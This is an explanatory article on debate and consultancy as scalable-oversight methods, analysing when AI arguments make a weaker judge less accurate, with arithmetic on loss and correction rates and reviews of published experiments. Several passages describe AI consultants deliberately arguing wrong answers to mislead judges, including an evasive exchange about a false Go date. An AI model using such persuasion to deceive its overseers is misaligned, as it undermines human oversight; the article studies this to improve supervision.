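# When AI debate or advice makes a judge less accurate than answering alone

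## Debate, consultancy and the judge who answers alone

Debate and consultancy are procedures for checking the answers of an AI that is more capable or better informed than its checker. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge then decides which answer is correct. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one AI, which argues for one answer, before deciding. The judge may be a person or an AI model, and is usually weaker than the AI it hears. Researchers study both procedures as forms of scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI that should keep working as AI becomes more capable than its supervisors. In several experiments, however, judges got fewer questions right after hearing the arguments than they did alone, mainly because they gave up answers that had been correct.

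### Why weaker judges supervise stronger AI

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the kind of output that scored well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training rewards the model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is.

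Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a remedy in *AI safety via debate*. They started from what a human can still do as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise good performance of others they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. In still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to find, but a second AI could point them out. The first AI could then reply, and the exchange could continue until it reached a statement simple enough for the judge to check. They compared this to the board game Go. A novice cannot rate a single move by a champion program, but can watch two copies of the program play the game out from that move and count the score.

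The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors supported it with a theorem that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation (roughly, computation whose running time grows manageably with the size of the problem) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a manageable amount of memory. A judge who checks answers directly reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. They offered this as an analogy and left it to experiments to show whether human judges are good enough. They also worried that a debater might open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that no reply would change the judge's mind. The opposite case, in which the judge starts with a true belief and a skilled debater argues against it, matters more here.

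### One question under four protocols

In an invented example, a judge must decide whether Venus or Mars takes longer to rotate once. The answer is Venus, which takes about 243 Earth days, while Mars takes little more than one. The judge partly remembers this.

*Answering alone.* The judge sees the question and the two options, and picks one. Its unassisted accuracy, p, is the share of questions it gets right this way. A known question is one that the judge answers correctly unassisted. Some known questions are lucky guesses, since a random guess between two options is right half the time.

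In *consultancy*, the experimenter assigns the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer, Mars, it might argue that Venus is closer to the sun and completes its orbit in 225 days, against 687 for Mars, so Venus must also spin faster. The figures are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The judge can usually question the consultant over a few rounds before deciding.

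In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for whichever answer it would choose. A capable model picks Venus and explains why, and a judge who trusts it does well. But on the smaller number of questions that the model gets wrong, the judge may be misled, because the model argues fluently for the wrong answer and nobody objects.

*Debate.* One AI defends Venus and another defends Mars. The Mars debater makes the argument about orbits. The Venus debater answers that the length of a planet's year does not fix the length of its day, and cites the 243 days. The judge reads both sides and decides. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, neither debater had to lie, because both chose their own answers and could choose the same one. Most later experiments assign opposing answers, so one debater has to defend the wrong one. Some designs fall in between. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging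 strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also scored an open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other has to oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a proposer and a critic who is free to agree.

### Why a consultant who is wrong half the time is a harsh test

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They described it as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which a human consults one untrusted expert who tries to mislead them half the time. Because of this even split, a judge who knows nothing has a 50% chance of being right in either protocol.

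A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that split. Let q be the share of questions on which the consultant defends the correct answer. Suppose the judge simply adopts the consultant's answer on a share d of the questions, whatever its merits, and relies on its own knowledge for the rest. Its accuracy is then

dq + (1 − d)p.

A judge that is 70% accurate alone and defers to the consultant on 40% of questions drops to 62% if the consultant is assigned its answers and is right half the time (q = 50%). If the consultant chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time, the same judge rises to 78%. With assigned answers, any deference lowers the accuracy of a judge who can do better than chance, whereas in open consultancy deference raises accuracy as long as the AI is right more often than the judge.

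Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should switch to the open version. He defines it as a training method in which the AI picks a side and justifies it, a non-expert rates how likely that side is to be correct, and the rating serves as the AI's reward. If truths are easier to argue for than falsehoods, this reward should push even a scheming AI towards the truth. Kenton and colleagues use the term more loosely, without the training, and most later experiments follow them. One commenter under Roger's post doubted that truths are easier to argue for. A strong model can write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who sees only one of them, rather than both as in a debate, may well accept it.

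One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments also replied to Roger and explained the even split. If a model is known to be right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always deferring to it, without supervising it at all. That would make differences between protocols hard to see, so the experiments started from 50%. The researcher added that nobody meant this kind of consultancy for practical use. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that an even split also gives an experiment equal statistical power on the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong. But it cannot show how judges treat an adviser they know to be usually right, which is the situation most users of AI are in.

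Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because it is hard on the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this about their own comparison, and Elasky and colleagues call consultancy artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen and colleagues, also tested double consultancy, in which a separate consultant argues for each answer and the two do not reply to each other. On easy questions, judges scored 73.5% with a single consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate, so nearly all of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing a case for both answers. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so the exchange between debaters also helped, though less than adding a second consultant did. A finding that debate beats consultancy therefore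 doesn't establish whether either makes the judge more accurate than answering alone.

### Three comparisons that all pass for "no help"

To find out whether the judge needed help, an experimenter has to compare that judge with one who answered alone. There are three common ways to do this.

One baseline is a separate group, or a separate run of the same model, that answers the questions directly. Kenton and colleagues call this direct question-answering. Another is the same judge's answer before getting help. Michael and colleagues had judges state their probabilities at the start of each session, and Recchia and colleagues collected probabilities before and after people talked to a model. The last is answer-only judging, in which the judge sees the AI's proposed answer but none of its arguments. Elasky and colleagues use this as the nearest equivalent to an ordinary AI grader and distinguish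 it from direct answering, which they think measures how hard the task is.

The three can give conflicting results for a single protocol. In a hypothetical open consultancy on 100 two-option questions, the adviser is right on 80, and judges get 72 right after hearing its arguments.

| What "no help" means | Correct without help | Verdict on the 72 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate group answers directly | 74 | Help costs 2 answers |
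| The same judges, before the arguments | 70 | Help brings 2 answers |
| Judges see the proposed answer only | 79 | The arguments cost 7 answers |

The numbers are invented but plausible. Judges who know that advice is coming may think less hard about their first answer, and small groups differ by chance, so 74 and 70 can both be reasonable estimates of how well judges do alone. Judges who see only the proposed answer mostly accept it, so they score close to the adviser's 80. Arguments give judges reasons to reject an answer, and a clumsy argument can lead them to reject a correct one.

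Each comparison suits a different decision. Deciding whether to offer help at all requires the separate group. Finding out which answers changed requires testing the same judge before and after, because a rise from 70 to 72 correct answers might mean two corrections, or twelve corrections and ten new errors. Answer-only judging shows whether the arguments help enough to justify including them when the judge already has the answer.

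Answer-only judging also changes the task from producing a solution to choosing one whenever the judge would otherwise have to produce it. In one pairing from Elasky and colleagues, on abstract grid puzzles, the judge model solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and the stronger model solved 62.5%. A judge who accepted every answer from the stronger model would be right about 62.5% of the time without checking any of them, and the gain over 12.5% would look like successful oversight.

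For this reason, Recchia and colleagues want protocols to also beat simple deference to the model. They re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a chat model had outscored both people alone and the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who took more than one turn of conversation were significantly less likely to answer correctly. The team suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that raises the pair's score without anyone judging an argument.

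### Why the early studies could hardly show harm

Before 2025, most of the evidence on debate came from reading comprehension tasks with information asymmetry, in which the AIs, or people standing in for them, could read a source that the judge could not. This approach goes back to Irving and colleagues. In 2018 AI was stronger than people at few tasks, so they replaced an AI that "thinks better" with one that "knows more". The judge in their experiment was an image classifier recognising handwritten digits from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater first committed to their answers and then took turns revealing six pixels.

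In the first studies with human judges, written arguments did not improve accuracy. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people who had not read the full text one argument for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well with arguments as without.

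Michael and colleagues reported the first clear success for debate. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued over questions about science-fiction stories, and the judge saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate lost its advantage (78%, against 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then found that debate beat consultancy with AI debaters on the same kind of story. Human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the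 answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Making consultants more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it.

These results come from an earlier generation of models, but the study design is the more lasting limitation. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%. The debates were about fiction the judges had not read, so they had almost no prior opinion for a debater to change. The team listed the lack of tests on judges with strong prior views as a limitation.

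Whether consultancy helps depends on how accurate the judge would be alone. Let t be the share of correct consultants whom the judge believes and f the share of wrong ones, which is the judge's false positive rate. If half the consultants are correct, the judge's accuracy is ½ + ½(t − f), so a judge who would score 50% alone gains whenever t is greater than f. In the human consultancies, f was 40% and overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that t was about 88%. That is a gain of 24 points over 50%, but a judge who would score 90% alone and reacted to consultants in the same way would lose 16 points.

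Such a judge would presumably be harder to fool, but the early studies give few hints about how much harder. One hint comes from the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, which rewarded well-placed confidence and subtracted a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, but −1.24 in human consultancies and −1.16 and −1.20 in the two settings with GPT-4. In every setting except human debate, then, the average judge scored worse than one who put 50% on each answer and stopped at once.

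Hiding the story from the judge also makes it harder to tell what kind of help the judge is getting. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which Elasky and colleagues take as a sign that part of the gain came from fetching evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues tested several question sets with no hidden source and found mixed results compared with the judge answering alone. On such questions, the judge may already have the right answer before hearing any arguments, and an argument can then lead it to a wrong one. When does help lose more correct answers than it gains?

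## How help can fix some answers and still lower the total

Help lowers a judge's accuracy when it turns more correct answers wrong (losses) than wrong answers right (corrections). The balance depends partly on how readily the judge changes its correct and wrong answers, and partly on how many of each it had before getting help.

### Break-even accuracy

Let p be the judge's unassisted accuracy. The loss rate, l, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after help. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. After help, the judge has the correct answers it kept, p(1 − l), plus the wrong answers it corrected, (1 − p)c. Its accuracy is therefore

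p(1 − l) + (1 − p)c,

and subtracting p gives the change:

(1 − p)c − pl.

The change is zero when c = p(c + l), which gives the break-even accuracy:

p* = c/(c + l).

At these two rates, help raises the accuracy of a judge who starts below p* and lowers the accuracy of a judge who starts above it. The formula for the change is exact for any set of questions scored before and after help, but the rates from one set may not hold on another.

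Suppose that with help, a judge corrects 45% of its wrong answers (c) and spoils 12% of its correct ones (l). The correction rate is almost four times the loss rate, but a judge that is right 95% of the time alone would still become less accurate. In 20 questions, it would start with 19 correct answers and one wrong one, and could expect to lose about 2.3 correct answers and gain about 0.5. At these rates, help lowers the total for any judge whose accuracy alone is above about 79%, because a more accurate judge has more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

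Equivalently, help raises accuracy only if c/l is greater than p/(1 − p). Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, point out that a judge with 90% accuracy must change its wrong answers at nine times the rate of its correct ones to stay at 90%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that the required ratio rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a loss rate above about 5% lowers the total even if the judge corrects every error. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had earlier separated a model's ability to keep correct answers from its ability to fix wrong ones.

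In an experiment, Tang and Lin gave five language models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After each answer, they told the model that another assistant, a specialist in the field, had answered the opposite. All five models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their correct ones, but their accuracy still fell by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. Mistral-7B corrected 65.6% of its errors and lost 11.4% of its correct answers, a ratio of almost six to one. Because 87.7% of its initial answers were correct, it needed a ratio of about seven to one to keep its accuracy from falling.

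Three of four newer models, tested on 250 questions, also lost accuracy. The exception, Claude Opus 4.8, corrected only 14.8% of its errors (four answers) but lost 1.4% of its correct answers (three). The difference is too small to count as a real gain, but it shows that an accurate judge can keep its accuracy with few corrections if it loses hardly any correct answers. The test was harsher than consultancy because the other assistant always disagreed with the model, so it was wrong whenever the model had been right.

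The adviser's accuracy affects both rates. If a judge gives up a correct answer 24% of the time when a consultant argues against it, and never otherwise, the loss rate is 12% with a consultant who is wrong half the time. It falls to 2.4% with an open consultant who is wrong on 10% of the questions the judge had right.

Reitich found an even larger contrast by swapping the roles of two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, on the same 500 arithmetic problems. When Llama read Mistral's worked solutions before answering, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors but lost 114 of its 419 correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 errors and lost 10 of its 173 correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates of correction and loss therefore apply only to the judge, helper and questions tested.

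### A workload of 1,000 questions

Most real workloads mix easy and hard questions. In a hypothetical workload, a judge answering alone is 95% accurate on 700 easy questions and 55% accurate on 300 hard ones. The judge gets help on every question, with a loss rate of 12% and a correction rate of 45% on both kinds.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Correct unassisted | 665 | 165 | 830 |
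| Losses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Corrections | 16 | 61 | 77 |
| Correct after help | 601 | 206 | 807 |

Help loses the judge about 64 answers net on the easy questions and gains it about 41 on the hard ones, so it gets 807 right instead of the 830 it would get alone. Better arguments for the right side of the easy questions would not be enough to make up the loss on them. The judge alone had only 35 easy questions wrong, so correcting all of them would still leave it 45 answers down on the easy questions. To do at least as well as it does alone, it would have to lose fewer of its correct answers or get help only on the hard questions.

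The overall result depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. With 600 easy and 400 hard questions and the same rates, the judge would get about 55 fewer easy questions right and about 55 more hard ones right. An experimenter who looked only at the total would conclude that help made no difference, even though nearly 190 answers had switched between right and wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) calls this number churn, to distinguish it from the net change.

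Real data also show small net changes made up of many corrections and many new errors. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 models to review their own answers without any new information. On 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 correct ones to wrong, a net fall of 1.1 percentage points. About 89% of its original answers were correct, so losing only 5.4% of them outweighed correcting 35.0% of its errors. Accuracy can also rise for one group of judges while it falls for another. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that consultancy lowered people's accuracy by only 1.4 points overall, but one group's accuracy fell by 7.5 points and the other's rose by 5.

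A reader also can't recover the two rates from published totals. Reitich shows this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its work on school maths problems. The eight-answer drop could come from anything between eight losses with no corrections and 17 losses with nine corrections. Since only nine answers were wrong at the start, the correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

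### Why easy and hard questions need separate rates

The workload above used the same two rates for easy and hard questions. That simplification is unlikely to be true, because a judge who can work out an answer will probably defend it better than one with a vague hunch. The next table compares the original workload with one in which the judge keeps its answers to easy questions but gives way on hard ones.

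| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same rates** | | | |
| Losses | 80 of 665 (12%) | 20 of 165 (12%) | 100 of 830 (12%) |
| Corrections | 16 of 35 (45%) | 61 of 135 (45%) | 77 of 170 (45%) |
| Net change | −64 | +41 | −23 |
| **Different rates** | | | |
| Losses | 33 of 665 (5%) | 66 of 165 (40%) | 99 of 830 (12%) |
| Corrections | 21 of 35 (60%) | 55 of 135 (41%) | 76 of 170 (45%) |
| Net change | −12 | −11 | −23 |

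The two cases have the same pooled rates and the same overall result, but they call for different policies. In the first case, the judge should get help on the hard questions. In the second, help lowers accuracy on both kinds of question, so an experimenter who relied on the pooled rates would expect help on the hard questions to add 41 correct answers, when it would actually lose 11.

Reitich measured a similar error when Mistral solved arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity with help from Llama's solutions. A single pair of rates, pooled across levels, predicted accuracy on an even mix of levels to within 0.8 percentage points on average, partly because errors at different levels cancelled out. When all the target problems came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to about 3.8 points.

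Estimating separate rates takes more data. In a test of 200 easy questions, a judge with 95% accuracy gives only ten wrong answers from which to estimate c. If the true rate is 45%, chance could easily produce two corrections or seven. But c matters little there. At 95% accuracy, lowering the loss rate by one percentage point raises final accuracy as much as raising the correction rate by 19 points, and the test has 190 correct answers from which to estimate l. On hard questions, the two rates matter about equally, and there are plenty of both correct and wrong answers.

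It can also be difficult to tell in advance which questions are hard. Reitich studied a setup where one model chose between two candidate answers to school maths problems, and tested whether six features of the problems, including length and number of sentences, predicted when this step helped and when it hurt. None predicted this well. Sentence count did best, but Reitich picked it after looking at all six, so this result is exploratory.

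### Some of the correct answers are guesses

In the simplest model of guessing between two options, the judge truly knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then

p = k + (1 − k)/2,

so k = 2p − 1. In the workload, the judge truly knows 90% of the easy answers but only 10% of the hard ones. Of its 165 correct answers to hard questions, 30 come from knowledge and 135 from luck.

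A high loss rate on hard questions is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone argued the judge out of something it knew. Suppose the judge learns nothing from the arguments and guesses again wherever it had guessed before. On the hard questions, about half of its 135 lucky guesses become wrong and about half of its 135 unlucky ones become right. The loss rate is 41% and the correction rate is 50%, although accuracy hasn't changed and the judge has kept every answer it knew. On the easy questions, the same behaviour produces a loss rate of less than 3%. The formula for the change in accuracy still holds, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer and losing it lowers the total by one.

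Examiners have corrected for guessing in this way for about a century. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, describe 21 scoring methods, including one that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. On a two-option test with no blanks, this gives a score of 2p − 1, where p is the share of questions answered correctly. They also note that most examinees have partial knowledge and make informed guesses, which the simple model leaves out. Under the correction, a judge that is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% right would count as knowing 40% of the answers, though it knows none for certain.

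False beliefs cause a different problem for the guessing correction. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people were right only 41.3% of the time before a debate, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start from a mistaken belief. The correction would give these people a negative amount of knowledge. It is best used as a rough indication of how many answers to hard questions may be lucky guesses, and a judge's stated confidence is a better guide to which answers those are.

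### Judges change answers without any help

A model may answer the same question differently the second time, because it samples its words at random and because small changes in a prompt can affect the result. If an experimenter records a judge's answer, supplies arguments and records another answer, some of the losses and corrections would have happened without the arguments. To measure how many, the experimenter needs a re-ask control, in which the judge answers a second time without any arguments.

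Tang and Lin included a control that asked each model to reconsider the question carefully, without mentioning another assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 5.7% of its correct answers in this control and 22.0% when an anonymous assistant disagreed. Combined with the rates at which it corrected wrong answers, these losses imply that its accuracy fell by about 4 points after re-asking alone and about 16 points after disagreement. Roughly a quarter of the apparent damage from disagreement therefore occurred when the model was simply asked again.

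Corrections need the same check. In the re-ask control, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 39.2% of its errors, a rate that would look impressive after a debate. But it also lost 7.8% of its correct answers, and because it had many more correct answers than errors, it made about 130 corrections and 130 losses. Random variation of this kind inflates both rates but barely changes accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 had far more losses than corrections in the control, which suggests that for some models, a request to reconsider acts as a hint that the answer was wrong.

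Reitich ran a comparable check on code. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28. When it also received material written by Mistral, it broke 100. Without the first figure, a reader would attribute all 100 failures to the extra material.

The control has to match the helped condition in everything but the help. Zhang compared five ways of asking 11 models to review their answers. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and instructions that pushed harder for a change added more losses than corrections. A neutral request is therefore a poor control for a protocol that tells the judge to look for mistakes. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) tests systems that answer questions about videos and separates the change in accuracy before the system receives any new footage from the change afterwards. An experimenter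 could do the same for a debate by recording the judge's answer after it reads the instructions and again after it reads the arguments.

### A first answer can change how the judge listens

Carro and colleagues counted losses and corrections by asking judges for a first answer within the same session. But committing to an answer may change how a judge treats the arguments.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* using language models, which, unlike people, can answer a question and then face it again with no memory of their answer. The models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The researchers showed the model its first answer in some runs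 and hid it in others. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice didn't oppose it.

An experiment that shows judges their first answers may therefore record fewer losses and fewer corrections than would occur if judges went straight to the arguments. If seeing the first answer reduced both rates by the same proportion, p* would stay the same and only the size of the gain or loss would shrink. But it might well protect correct answers more than wrong ones, or the reverse, which would also change p*.

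Hiding the first answer from a model judge removes this influence but increases random variation. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used the runs with a hidden answer and blank advice as their baseline for changes of mind. With human judges, an experimenter can ask only some of them for a first answer, then compare the two groups' final accuracy. If it differs, the measured loss and correction rates apply only to judges who give an answer first. Using a separate unassisted group avoids the problem but shows only whether the total rose or fell.

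## Nine question sets judged by weaker models

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate and consultancy against a judge model answering alone on nine sets of questions. Khan and colleagues had already tested an unassisted judge, but mainly on stories that the judge couldn't read, so it gave few correct answers that debate or consultancy could overturn. In six of the nine sets, the judge could see all the information the debaters had. The DeepMind team concluded that future evaluations should try to get debate to beat direct answering, and later experiments made the same comparison.

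The models are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on code and logic problems and found that debate improved on its baselines once the judge was above a certain capability level.

| Question set | Subject | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story |
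| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | Science questions from the same source | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | School maths, with two computer programs as the options | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logic problems, with two chains of reasoning as the options | Nothing |
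| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

The team drew 128 questions from each set and gave the judge two options for each. Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, wrote all the arguments in the main experiments. In a debate, two copies each wrote three turns of up to 150 words. They wrote at the same time in each round, so each copy saw only the other's turns from earlier rounds. For every turn, the model drafted four versions and chose the one it rated most persuasive.

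Four models served as judges: Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Each read the transcript and answered without writing out its reasoning first. The team prompted the models to debate but did not train them for it, whereas the theory behind debate predicts accurate judgments only once training has brought the debaters to their best play.

### Debate against answering alone

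The effect of debate depended on the judge and on whether an article was hidden.

| Judge | Hidden article (3 sets) | Text only, nothing hidden (5 sets) | Images (1 set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse than alone | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

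When the article was hidden from the judges, debate raised the accuracy of every judge except Gemma 7B. But all four judges did best when they could read the article, so where debate helped, it only partly made up for the missing text.

A sample debate from Kenton and colleagues shows how this recovery can work. The question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct join. The first debater argued from this that the two ducts are the same, because one is part of the other, while the second argued that they are different. The quotation contained the answer, so the judge could ignore both arguments and still answer correctly.

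On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, the debaters had no such quotations to offer. Two of the four judges did worse with debate than alone, and only GPT-3.5 did significantly better. Even that gain is uncertain, because its p-value was 0.037 and a strict correction for testing four judges on the same questions would require one below 0.0125. Gemini Pro 1.0 was about as good a judge as GPT-3.5 overall, so the difference between their results may be due to chance. The team concluded that debate gave such judges little or no benefit.

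Khan and colleagues had seen something similar. Besides their main experiment on stories, they ran a smaller test on question sets without a hidden text, where debate did no better than direct answering and sometimes did worse. The judge was always the same model as the debaters, so these results are comparable to those from Gemini Pro 1.5 judging copies of itself. They left open what would happen with a weaker judge, and Kenton and colleagues designed their study partly to find out.

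The evidence of losses applies to the five text-only sets as a group. The DeepMind team also plotted each set separately, but it tested for significance only within the three groups. Results from a single set of 128 questions would be weak evidence of where the losses occurred. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 points either way on one set, against about 3.4 points on all 640 questions. However, the group mixes school maths with science questions that are hard even for experts, so pooling could hide a loss on one set behind a gain on another.

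Each judge answered the same questions alone and after a debate, so the team could have counted how many right answers became wrong after the debate and how many wrong answers became right. It reported only overall accuracy.

### Consultancy against the same baseline

Consultancy did worse than debate. The team ran it twice on every question, with the consultant defending the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. On the text-only sets with nothing hidden from the judge, debate made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate than answering alone, and judges were even less accurate with a consultant. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge on the image questions, and consultancy made it significantly less accurate than answering alone.

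The consultant was wrong half the time, so a judge that was 75% accurate alone would have had to accept, for example, 90% of the consultant's correct answers and only 40% of the wrong ones to match that score.

Judges sometimes rejected a wrong answer that a consultant argued for. In one sample exchange, the consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996, when the correct answer was 2016. The judge asked for the program, the player and a source. The consultant named a program called Handtalk but no player, and said records from the period were hard to find. The judge asked again, got another evasion and chose 2016. The judge probably had an advantage because it was the same model as the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, and may well have known the answer already.

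Developers had trained all the arguing models to be honest, among other things, and Kenton and colleagues note that this may also have made the consultants assigned wrong answers less persuasive. They suggest repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful. Such models might mislead judges more often.

### Why debate made two judges worse

The team offered a different explanation for each of the two judges that lost accuracy. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so their arguments couldn't help it on questions with no hidden article.

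Both explanations account for why debate didn't help the judge, but not for why it made the judge less accurate. A judge that learned nothing from a debate could have kept its own answer and scored the same as before. To score lower, it must have given up correct answers because of something in the debate.

Confusion is enough to explain Gemma 7B's results. Debate left its accuracy about the same when an article was hidden from it and lowered its accuracy when nothing was hidden. A judge would show the same pattern if it kept its own view on 80% of questions and, after reading the debate, picked a side at random on the other 20%. If it was right 52% of the time alone, as a judge might be without the article, its accuracy would hardly change (51.6%). If it was right 75% of the time alone, as it might be with nothing hidden, its accuracy would drop to 70%.

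When the team added six worked examples to the prompt, Gemma 7B failed to give usable answers to debates on three of the question sets, which supports the idea that it struggled with the format. The researchers suspected that the text had become too long for it. In the main experiments, though, judges rarely gave invalid answers, so these cannot explain the loss of accuracy there. Gemma 7B also used the article well when it read it directly, which suggests that it had more trouble weighing two opposed arguments than reading.

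Gemini Pro 1.5 became more accurate after judging debates between copies of itself when they could read an article that it couldn't, and less accurate when they had no such advantage. This is consistent with debates helping by giving the judge information, but its mistakes suggest that it could also have learned from debaters who had no extra information. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that it had judged wrongly, 12 about logic problems and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The debater with the correct answer had often pointed out the flaw in the opposing argument, but the judge had failed to use this.

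The TruthfulQA mistakes had more varied causes. Six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer used an interpretation that supported it. In two more, that debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. The honest debater argued poorly in another two. Of the remaining two, one was caused by an error in the judge's logic and one couldn't be settled without outside information. Ambiguity could plausibly make debate less accurate than answering alone, because a judge that would have answered correctly using the ordinary reading may be persuaded by a cleverer one. However, the analysis covers only mistakes and does not record whether the judge would have been right alone, so the judge might have got some of the 24 questions wrong without a debate too.

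The team also suggested a cause that could affect all four judges. Developers mostly test models on direct questions, choose training methods that improve those test results, and train on conversations in which users ask questions and expect answers. Judging a debate is a less familiar task, so a model might be better at answering than at judging, even when both require the same knowledge.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Judges favoured one answer position over the other more strongly in debates than under the other protocols, as one would expect if the task was unfamiliar. But adding six worked examples to the prompt did not significantly improve their performance. Unfamiliarity could still be a cause, since a few examples are a weak substitute for training, and the team proposed fine-tuning judges on debates as the proper test. It can't be the only cause, though, because three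 of the four judges did benefit from debate when it gave them information they lacked.

Later evidence partly supports the explanations based on the judge's strength. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, some of the judges that didn't improve summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it much. Others were already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones. As in 2024, these findings better explain why debate didn't help than why it might do harm.

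### Extra rounds, better arguments and a judge that reasons first

Kenton and colleagues changed several features of the debate procedure and found that few mattered. If judges lost correct answers because debates were too short or clumsy, better debates should have fixed the problem.

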